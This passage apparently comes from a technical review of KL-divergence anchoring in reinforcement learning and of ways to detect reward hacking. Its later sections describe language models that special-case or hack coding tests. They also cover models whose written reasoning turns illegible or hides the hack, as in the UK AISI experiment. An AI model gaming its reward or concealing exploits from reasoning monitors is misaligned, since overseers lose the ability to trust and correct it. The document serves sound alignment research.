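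A developer could also anchor the drafts by adding up the KL divergences computed after each loop. This would take little extra computation, since both models already produce the hidden states, but more memory. Storing log-probabilities for every loop already limited the RLTT runs to half as many tokens at a time on each GPU as the GRPO runs.

RLTT raised the average accuracy of Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on five mathematics benchmarks to 51.2%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Both methods used four loops and the same KL anchor on the last loop, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the gain came from where the reward applied, not from the anchor. There were no runs without the anchor or with it extended to the earlier loops.

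The intermediate computation did change. On 30 mathematics problems, the similarity between the hidden states after the second and final loops was 0.87 with RLTT and 0.79 with GRPO (the maximum is 1). Each figure compares loops within one trained model, so neither measures drift from the reference. But they suggest that freedom in the earlier loops can be useful, because a strong anchor on every loop might have kept the second loop's hidden state from moving closer to the final one.

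### Exploration beyond the usable latents

Randomly changing a latent vector can produce an input unlike anything the model has learned to use, whereas any token it samples is one it has seen in training. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability. In its design, each latent thought is a weighted average of the embeddings of ten likely tokens. Training adds Gumbel noise to these weights, which imitates random sampling from token probabilities. If exploration leaves the region of usable latents, which the paper calls the latent manifold, the model often generates text without stopping.

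The paper limits this problem in two ways. First, training starts from a model that has already learned latent reasoning from examples. Second, responses that reach the length limit receive an advantage of zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages them. The code also leaves them out of the group's average reward, so they don't distort the scores of the other responses.

The objective also contains a KL penalty at every step, which still applies to responses with zero advantage. The penalty may not correct them, because it compares the next-step outputs of the trained and reference models given the same unusual vector, and the reference model hasn't learned to handle that vector either. The paper doesn't report the penalty's weight, β, or an experiment without the penalty, and it doesn't separately test masking overlong responses.

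Other results in *Latent-GRPO* suggest that an anchor alone is not enough. An earlier method, Soft-GRPO, has a similar stepwise penalty, but it lowered average accuracy on four hard math and science benchmarks from 27.0% to 24.4%. Latent-GRPO raised it to 41.7%. Ordinary GRPO with written reasoning reached 37.5%, and its reasoning was more than three times as long as Latent-GRPO's.

Much of the improvement came from fixing the direction of the updates. Soft-GRPO changes the log-probability of each token in the mixture in proportion to A(1 − e^(−Δ)), where Δ is initially the noise added to that log-probability. A correct answer makes the token more likely when Δ = 1, where the factor is 0.63, but less likely when Δ = −1, where the factor is −1.72. Latent-GRPO shifts the noise to keep it positive and reverses the gradient if later updates make Δ negative. Without this correction, performance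 collapsed. A stronger anchor would slow the wrong-direction updates but not correct them.

Another problem is that when two different first thoughts lead to correct answers, rewarding both can move the model toward a vector between them that leads to a wrong answer. The exact optimum from the exponential formula would keep both first thoughts, but a model that outputs a single vector cannot represent it. Latent-GRPO therefore chooses the correct response with the highest average log-probability in each group and ignores the first thoughts of the other correct responses. Removing this step also reduced accuracy and stability, especially on hard problems.

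Some methods have no anchor during reinforcement learning. Zheng and Lee, for example, omit the KL penalty so that the model can find ways of reasoning that differ from its supervised training. Instead, they decode the latent thoughts into text and reward consistency between the decoded steps. Their supervised stage includes a KL penalty, but it pulls the latents toward a standard Gaussian, which smooths the latent space without preserving earlier behaviour.

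*LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole block of latent thoughts by denoising, with Gaussian noise at each step. A velocity anchor would fit this design directly, but the paper's loss only clips the size of each update, which doesn't limit total drift. The model outperformed token-level reinforcement learning by 9.4 percentage points on code and 5.7 on mathematics. Latent training can therefore succeed without an anchor, though the comparison doesn't show what adding one would do.

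| Method | Source of randomness in a latent step | What the anchor compares during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepLatent* | Gaussian noise in the inputs to the latent block | Distributions of those inputs and of text tokens |
| *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* | None; the model samples only the final token | Token probabilities after the last loop |
| *Latent-GRPO* | Gumbel noise in the mixture weights | Distributions at each latent and text step |
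| Zheng and Lee | Gaussian noise in the latent vector | Nothing |
| Kang and colleagues | Gaussian noise at each denoising step | Nothing |

### Holding a plan to a learned prior

A latent plan is easier to anchor because the model usually draws it from an explicit distribution. SPiRL (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020), an early example from robotics, learns from recorded behaviour to represent short sequences of actions as latent skills. It also learns a prior that predicts how likely each skill is in a given situation. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose skills, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its choices and the prior. A robot facing a closed cupboard would start with skills that people had used in similar situations, instead of random movements. The prior stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it serves as a frozen reference model.

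Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Memory Palace*, use a prior that keeps changing. Their robot policy writes a sequence of latent tokens, stops when it chooses to, and decodes the sequence into actions. Training uses demonstrations and no task reward. One distribution, the posterior q, sees both the observation o and the demonstrated action a. The prior p sees only the observation. Training maximizes

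$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a\mid o,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o,a)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big)$$

The first term rewards plans from which the decoder can reconstruct the action. The second keeps those plans predictable from the observation alone. This matters because the robot has no demonstrated action when it operates, so it must draw its plans from the prior.

The KL term works like an anchor, except that training changes both of its distributions. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left 90% of the time, and the posterior always picks a plan that encodes the correct side. The average divergence from a frozen reference that gives each side 50% is 0.69 nats. A learned prior can shift to 90% left, which reduces the divergence to 0.33 nats without changing the plans. The remaining divergence is the information about the action that the observation didn't provide. A learned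 prior therefore limits how much information a plan adds, rather than how far behaviour moves from its starting point, as a frozen reference does.

On a real robot, the policy put a peg in a hole in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that generates actions by denoising. Each figure comes from 20 starting positions. The two policies differ in much more than the KL term, so the result is only weak evidence of how much that term contributed.

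### Anchoring the plan or the actions

Anchoring a plan limits changes in behaviour only if the plan keeps its meaning. Suppose a reference policy has two plans, left and right, and chooses each half the time. The table gives the divergence in nats after three possible changes:

| Change after training | Plan anchor | Anchor on the distribution of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the left plan | 0.69 | 0.69 |
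| Always chooses one plan, but both plans produce the same movements | 0.69 | 0 |
| Chooses plans as before, but the left plan hits the obstacle 50% of the time instead of 1% | 0 | 0.81 |

The plan anchor penalizes a harmless change in the second case and misses a dangerous one in the third. If the decoder that turns plans into actions is frozen, as in SPiRL, the third case cannot happen. The actions can't diverge by more than the plans do, and the plan anchor is equivalent to a full-path anchor. If the decoder is trainable, the developer also needs a penalty on the actions. A penalty on the actions given the plan would penalize the collision but not the first change, because it doesn't constrain the choice of plan. The output-token anchor has the same gap in a language model.

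When plans are long sequences of latent tokens, as in *Latent Memory Palace*, the developer can't compute the overall distribution of actions, so the practical option is to apply one penalty to the plan and another to the actions given the plan.

### When latents carry little of the computation

Anchoring latent thoughts protects the model's behaviour only as far as that behaviour depends on them. Kshirsagar (2026) tested this dependence in chess in *The Weight of Silence*. Kshirsagar first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to explain and choose moves in writing, then used further supervised training to replace the first two sections of each explanation with four latent thoughts. Kshirsagar then trained the model using GRPO, with a reward that required a legal move and favoured better legal moves.

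The KL penalty in this last stage covered only the written tokens. Its reference was a frozen copy of the model that had already learned latent reasoning, because anchoring to the original Qwen3 would have penalized what the model had learned since. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and reduced false claims of checkmate in 100 positions from 19 to 0. The model still chose the best move only about 10% of the time.

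Kshirsagar then replaced or removed the latent thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning, and measured the share of legal moves in the same 100 positions:

| Contents of the four latent positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length as the average | 48% | 60% |
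| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

*The 58% in the first row differs from the earlier 61% because of small numerical variations between runs.*

Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector made no difference, so legal play did not depend on their content. In a larger test of the final model on 1,000 positions, fixed and random vectors still had no detectable effect, while removing the thoughts worsened performance by a small but statistically significant amount. The thoughts also contained little information about the board, since vectors from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

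The fixed vector acts like an infinitely strong anchor at test time, since it prevents any change in the latent thoughts. With this vector in place, the model still played 10 percentage points more legal moves after reinforcement learning than before it. An anchor on the latents would not have constrained whatever produced that gain. Squared distance would also have ranked the replacements in the wrong order, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original thought and so lies farther from it than the zero vector does. Random vectors did no harm, but zeros almost eliminated legal moves.

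In a variant of the experiment, Kshirsagar sampled the latent thoughts as tokens, so that the reward could train them directly. The share of legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%. The KL penalty still covered only the written tokens, because the KL divergence between the sampled thoughts and the reference model's deterministic vectors was not well defined. This variant used an approximate gradient, so its weaker result doesn't prove that better latent thoughts would be useless.

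The study covers one base model, one domain and one training run per stage, and other models do appear to use their latents. Kshirsagar cites Switch, which reasons about mathematics partly in latent vectors. On problems that Switch had solved with its latent steps, replacing the latent vectors with random ones of the same length reduced accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and skipping the steps reduced it by 19. In looped models, every token passes through the loops, so the model cannot easily ignore them. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* reports that limiting the RLTT-trained Ouro model to one loop cut its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 86.0% to 37.4%.

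A developer can run the fixed-vector test before deciding where to put the penalty. The test requires no training, only average latents and a second evaluation. If behaviour stays the same, as it did in chess, a penalty on the output tokens constrains more of what determines behaviour than a penalty on the latents. If performance falls, it depends on the content of the latents, which is a reason to anchor them.

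## Testing for reward hacking

The most direct test for reward hacking compares, over the course of training, the reward that the model trains on with a measure of the same goal that is not used in training. Hacking begins where the reward keeps rising and the other measure starts to fall. For the coding model, the reward could be the pass rate on the training tests, and the other measure could be the pass rate on hidden tests or reviewers' verdicts on a sample of patches.

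In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking precisely. They call the training reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference model's own behaviour, which rules out rewards that were wrong from the start. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. This threshold is lenient because it wouldn't count a model as hacking if its true reward had peaked and then fallen halfway back to the reference model's level, whereas a developer would usually want to stop at the peak.

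As in the matched comparisons described earlier, held-out metrics should be plotted against training reward rather than the number of training steps. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, then checked 12 other metrics. DDPO, which has no anchor, reduced the variety of images from 0.646 to 0.601, while DPOK, which penalizes the denoising steps, kept it at 0.643. But ImageReward fell further with DPOK (from 0.916 to 0.793) than with DDPO (to 0.897), so which method looks better depends on the held-out metric. The two methods also differ in more than the anchor.

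### Blocking hacks and taxing new skills

When both curves depend only on the finished output, exact training gives the same result under a full-path anchor and an output-distribution anchor of equal strength, so the curves diverge at the same point. An output-token anchor allows more hacking, as in the coding example, where it allowed 99.8% instead of 76%. Any advantage of anchoring the path rather than the output distribution must therefore come from real training, which stops short of the optimum, and from hacks that the output doesn't reveal.

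A patch that the model copied from the internet can be identical to one it worked out itself. An output-distribution anchor then penalizes both equally, but a full-path anchor also penalizes the search for an existing solution if the reference model seldom searched for one. It likewise penalizes any other hack that requires steps the reference model seldom took.

However, honest improvement can also require an unusual route, and the anchor penalizes a new skill as heavily as an equally rare hack. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured this cost on a counting task. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven:

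| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty on every sample, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Penalty on every sample, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

*The figures are the shares of images with the right number of objects, after 2,000 training steps.*

The penalty held back a skill the original model almost entirely lacked. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the anchored models might have caught up with longer training. GARDO, described below, penalizes only some of the images.

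### Penalizing the states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that penalizing changes in action probabilities can miss important changes in outcomes, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. One of their environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. One policy trained on the proxy was only a little more likely than the reference policy to give slightly less insulin, yet the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range.

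For example, suppose a controller makes 100 decisions, and at each one the reference has a 0.1% chance of an error that sends glucose out of range permanently. Training raises that chance to 1%. The patient then ends up out of range in 63% of cases instead of 10%. The two sets of final states diverge by 0.87 nats, but the actions diverge by an average of only 0.009 nats per decision.

The action divergences, summed over all decisions, equal the full-path divergence of 0.89 nats, so a full-path anchor registers the change. But the action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues test is averaged over time, and strengthening it to compensate would also penalize harmless changes of action more heavily. They prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a lower limit on the true reward.

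Their alternative compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over the trained policy's states and actions. Write χ² for this divergence, and r for the correlation between the true reward and the proxy under the reference policy. Let G_true and G_proxy be the trained policy's gains over the reference in average true reward and average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The theorem is

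$$G_{\mathrm{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

In standard-deviation units, the proxy is r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size √(1 − r²). A policy can raise the average of that error only by changing how often it visits each state, and the chi-squared divergence (χ²) limits how much it can gain that way. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

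Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward therefore needs weaker regularization. The developer doesn't know r, since it depends on the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths. The developer also can't compute the divergence directly, so their algorithm, ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and uses its output to estimate the ratio between the occupancy measures.

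The table gives the true reward in four environments:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference | No anchor | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, which cars can raise by blocking on-ramps | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
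| Tomato watering | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

*Higher is better. Figures are medians of five runs at the best anchor strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.*

Every run without an anchor ended below the reference. The action penalty prevented this but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments. In the glucose environment, most of the gain came from changing what the anchor compared, since a KL penalty on occupancy already reached −48.9. The same penalty reached only 6.86 in the tomato environment, so using chi-squared mattered more there. Comparing states without actions worked poorly for traffic, with a true reward of −2.18. The team used the true reward to pick the best penalty strengths, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

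For a chatbot that answers a single message, the entire response counts as one action, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools. A coding agent can reach the same repository contents through many sequences of commands. If the developer defines the state as the repository, an occupancy anchor works much like an output-distribution anchor applied throughout the task. If the state is the whole transcript, it already contains every step, so most of the difference between the two penalties disappears.

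The guarantee also depends on how well the reference's behaviour reveals the proxy's flaws. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that ORPO optimizes against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for broader classes of correlated proxies. It instead proposes robust optimization over a space of possible proxies.

### Heavy-tailed rewards and the KL penalty

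The chi-squared divergence has another advantage when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that their extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can then allow unlimited proxy reward with no real gain.

Suppose the chance that the reference model's reward exceeds a threshold t is 1/t³. The trained model raises that chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before:

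| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As t grows, the gain stays at about 15 while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t would raise the gain to about 1,500, and the divergence would still shrink toward zero. With an exponential tail, a gain of about 10 produced the same way would always require a divergence of about 10 nats.

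Extra reward that comes from errors in the reward model doesn't mean the outputs are better. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality has a light tail, then as the KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero, average quality ends up no higher than the reference model's, even though the proxy reward can be arbitrarily large.

Applying the KL penalty to the whole trajectory instead of only the output does not help. To extend their result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each trajectory by a factor that depends only on its reward. Trajectories with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence of the trajectory given the reward is zero. By the chain rule, the full-trajectory penalty is then as small as the penalty on the rewards alone. A penalty on the output tokens can't exceed the full-trajectory penalty, so it fails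 too. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on state occupancy has the same weakness.

Replacing KL divergence with χ² divergence helps. In the table, χ² rises as KL falls, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound still applies as long as the reward's variance under the reference model is finite. But χ² also penalizes new skills more heavily. If the reference model does something once in a thousand attempts, always doing it gives a χ² of 999, compared with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats.

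The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random and model-written text mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

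A pass-or-fail reward has no tail, so the theorem doesn't apply to the coding example. Coding models can hack such rewards despite a KL penalty. Light tails guarantee real improvement only if the errors are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this condition fails in practice, which would explain why earlier experiments found over-optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

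### Evidence from image models

Image models make hacking easy to see, and most published tests anchor the denoising steps. An early example is Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*. Their method takes two denoising chains for the same prompt and trains the model so that

$$\log\frac{p(\text{chain A})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain A})} - \log\frac{p(\text{chain B})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain B})} = \frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

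A model that satisfies this for every pair is optimal under a full-path anchor. Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 animals, with a reward for aesthetic quality that ignored the prompt. DDPO, without a KL penalty, eventually generated similar images for every animal. PRDP improved the images' appearance and still generated the right animals. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference.

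Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, report a closer comparison using Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the denoising steps. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval, the object-arrangement task. ImageReward, which neither version was trained on, rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it. On the legible-text task, the two versions scored 0.92 and 0.93, but ImageReward was 0.95 with the penalty and 0.58 without it. The penalty therefore reduced reward hacking at nearly equal training reward.

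GARDO (He et al.) is designed to reduce reward hacking without slowing the learning of legitimate skills. It applies the KL penalty on denoising steps only to the images whose rewards look most suspicious. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then subtracts the average of the other two rankings from the first. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The penalty applies to about 10% of images, those with the highest scores. The method also resets the reference model at least every 100 gradient steps and gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

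These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

HPSv3, another model of human preferences, is a better test here than ImageReward because GARDO uses ImageReward to choose which images to penalize. GARDO matched the unanchored model's training reward and avoided most of its drop in HPSv3 score, but still scored below the original model. By this measure, the selective penalty prevented most but not all of the hacking. The ablations don't separate the effect of choosing images from that of resetting the reference, and they don't test a penalty on a random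 10% of images. A hack that gets undeservedly high scores from all three reward models would escape the penalty.

GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after 400 steps when applied to a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. With a penalty on every image, the same algorithm took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90 on GenEval and scored 10.04 on HPSv3. Both HPSv3 scores were above the original model's, but diversity fell from 21.8 to about 14 in both cases.

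Zhu and colleagues' Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) varies the penalty with the reward. Like RAM, it adds noise to finished images and compares the trained model's velocities with those of the original model. It multiplies the penalty by the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same difference in velocity incurs nine times the penalty at a reward of 0.9 as at 0.1. The model can therefore change quickly where it is still failing, but is held closer to the original where it might begin to exploit the reward. Unlike GARDO, CRD also strengthens the penalty on images that received a high reward without exploiting it.

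This penalty keeps the trained model's sampling steps close to those of a fixed reference, the original model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Without guidance, the original model produces worse images, and a strong penalty would pull the trained model toward them. A separate term in CRD's loss fits estimated log-ratios of finished images to their rewards, using a second reference that changes during training.

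On GenEval, CRD scored 0.93 with an ImageReward of 0.98, while DiffusionNFT scored 0.92 with an ImageReward of 0.63. On legible text, DiffusionNFT scored 0.97 to CRD's 0.92, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81, while CRD's stayed at the original model's 0.87. GenEval is the fairer comparison because the two methods' task scores are closer there.

| Method | What the anchor compares | Where it applies |
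|---|---|---|
| PRDP | Probabilities of whole denoising chains | All images equally |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | Each denoising step | All images equally |
| GARDO | Each denoising step | About 10% of images, chosen by their final rewards |
| CRD | Velocities on finished images with noise added back | All images, in proportion to reward |
| Yan and colleagues | The finished image predicted at each late step, against the original model's image | Late steps only |

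None of these methods anchors only the finished images. Passaro and colleagues' distributional rewards compare finished images, but their experiments also kept the velocity anchor. The evidence therefore supports anchoring the steps over using no anchor, but it doesn't show whether anchoring only the distribution of finished images would work as well.

### Signs of hacking in the training logs

Near-identical samples are often the first visible sign of reward hacking. A developer can log the average distance between images for the same prompt, which is the diversity figure in the GARDO table. They can also compare images for different prompts, because DDPO's collapse in the *PRDP* experiment made different animals look alike. But a loss of variety doesn't prove that the reward is flawed. Jena and colleagues show that without regularization, the best policy for any reward with a single highest-scoring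 image produces only that image, even if the reward is perfect.

KL divergence is more informative when logged by step or token, because a modest total can hide a large change in a few places. In one model rewarded for majority votes, for example, divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens. In diffusion models, late steps normally carry more weight, so it is more useful to compare the profile across steps with the one from earlier in the same run. Unstable divergence is also a warning sign. When Zhu and colleagues let CRD's moving reference follow the trained model too quickly, divergence from the original model fluctuated widely, and the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds but still earned the text reward.

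A policy can hack its reward even when its KL divergence is low. In the heavy-tail example, the most extreme policy had a KL of only 0.0003 nats and earned its extra reward from one sample in 100,000. The log should therefore include the largest rewards in each batch as well as the average, although most batches would not contain a hack that rare.

Disagreement between reward models can give an earlier warning than any of these. GARDO tracks the average suspicion score and penalizes more images when that average exceeds its highest value in the previous 20 epochs. The clearest sign is still a training reward that rises while a held-out measure falls, as in the unanchored GARDO run, where GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73. This check has to continue throughout training. Yan and colleagues' method largely resisted hacking until the aesthetic score reached about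 7, after which its other scores began to fall.

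## Testing whether written reasoning stays readable and truthful

A held-out measure can reveal that a coding model has started to hack. Developers also read the model's reasoning to try to catch individual hacks, which works only if the reasoning is both legible and faithful. Reasoning can be one without the other. A model might plan a hack in jumbled words nobody can follow, or describe an honest fix in clear English and then special-case the tests.

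Anchoring the reasoning to a reference model can help keep it legible but make it less faithful. The anchor favours text that the reference model would have written, which is usually legible but may seldom mention hacking, so it may discourage a model that hacks from saying so. A grader can judge legibility from the reasoning alone, but has to compare the reasoning with the patch to judge faithfulness.

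### Readability when only the answer earns reward

The best-known case of unreadable reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. Its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

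DeepSeek anchored R1-Zero only weakly, using GRPO's KL penalty with β = 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. This kind of penalty also does little to prevent a switch to another fluent language, though it penalizes gibberish much more strongly. Suppose the reference model would switch from English to Chinese at a certain point in one attempt in a thousand, and would then continue in fluent Chinese. A model that always switched there would add 6.9 nats of KL divergence, for a penalty of 0.007 units of reward, however much Chinese followed. If it instead wrote 1,000 tokens of gibberish, and each added 6.9 nats, the penalty would be 6.9 units.

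Later measurements differ on how common illegible reasoning is. In 2025, the five models tested by Emmons and colleagues scored close to the maximum for legibility. In the same year, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models and found illegible passages in most of them, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. Legibility was worse on harder questions. The illegible text seemed to help models reach correct answers, since accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to rely on only the legible parts. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a review of how developers train open models, also mentions gibberish in GPT-5's reasoning.

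The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. The Chinese news article *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports observations by Bronson Schoen, who reads the reasoning of frontier models at the safety organization Apollo Research. Words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more frequent during training. By Schoen's own rough estimate, they kept close to their English meaning a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. Schoen thinks this happened because nothing in training pushed the reasoning toward standard English.

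By contrast, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks and found legibility scores of at least 3.94 out of 4 under every reward they tried. They trained for at most 2,000 steps, so longer training might have changed the language more.

If Schoen is right, an anchor should help, because it supplies the missing pressure toward ordinary text. None of these measurements tests this by comparing runs that differ only in the anchor. The closest evidence is older and concerns outputs rather than reasoning. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the KL penalty, it wrote strings of repeated words. This makes it plausible that an anchor prevents gibberish in reasoning, but R1-Zero shows that a KL term alone is not enough.

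### The UK AISI experiment

Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of UK AISI found a case in which a KL penalty made reasoning less faithful. While reading transcripts from open models they had been training on coding tasks with known flaws, they noticed that a model trained with the penalty hacked without mentioning it, whereas a model trained without the penalty described its hacks. Their follow-up, published in June 2026, tests whether this difference holds up.

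*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes tasks in which three hacks work on every problem. A submission can make every comparison come out as equal, end the program before the tests check anything, or change the reported result to a pass. The system prompt describes these flaws and includes a request not to exploit them. The reward depends on passing the tests, apart from a small formatting component that soon becomes constant. The team kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so hacking was the only dependable way to earn reward.

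The team trained with DAPO, adding back the KL penalty that GRPO uses, with β = 0.02. The team then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the submitted code. An attempt counted as unfaithful if the trained model hacked without reasoning about it, or reasoned about a hack but did not carry it out.

The open model Olmo-3-32b learned to hack with and without the penalty, but its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty in all three random seeds. In a single seed of Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The team suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems made it write honest-looking reasoning even without an anchor.

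The KL penalty supplied only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, but UK AISI cites Vassoyan and colleagues' finding that a contribution as low as 1% can constrain exploration. In the earlier example where the reference model mentions hacks in 0.1% of attempts, always mentioning them would add 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.02, that subtracts 0.14 from the reward, compared with the 4 points that a successful hack earned in these runs. The penalty is too small to stop the hacking, but it can still determine whether the model mentions it, because silent and disclosed hacks earn the same reward.

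The team also tried two remedies that kept a KL penalty. Applying it only to the output tokens roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. (One sentence in the post places the penalty only on the reasoning, but the figure caption, the summary and the surrounding explanation all place it on the output.) Subtracting 0.5 points whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful brought faithfulness to about 100%. However, the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy that judge.

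### Why the hacks became silent

UK AISI favours the explanation that the anchor penalty suppresses text about the hack. The model cannot solve the problems honestly, so the reward trains it to hack. These hacks are simple enough to carry out without first writing about them, so mentioning them earns no extra reward. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back toward the reference model's, which describes an honest attempt. If the model had to work out a hack in writing, the reward would favour that reasoning and could outweigh the penalty.

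This account requires that models can hack without written reasoning. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on four sets of tasks with known exploits. The models could almost always find an exploit without written reasoning. The test measured ability, and the team notes that safety training would usually keep such models from using the exploits.

Divergence from the reference on reasoning tokens was much lower in the unfaithful run than in the run that rewarded faithfulness. Suppression would predict this difference, but so would any other explanation in which the reasoning stays the same while the code changes.

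The post considers three other explanations:

- **Habits from earlier training.** A model that has seen many honest solutions may keep writing in that style whatever code it submits. This could account for the 70% of unfaithful reasoning in Qwen without a penalty, but not for Olmo, whose reasoning was faithful without one.
- **Memorization.** Because the same three hacks solve every problem, the model may learn to produce them automatically. The team doubts this because Olmo learned the same hacks without the penalty and still described them.
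- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work out the hack inside the network, without using the written text. The team would expect a model that reasons this way to misbehave more widely than one that has memorized a trick, and the silent hackers did not show much higher rates of misbehaviour elsewhere.

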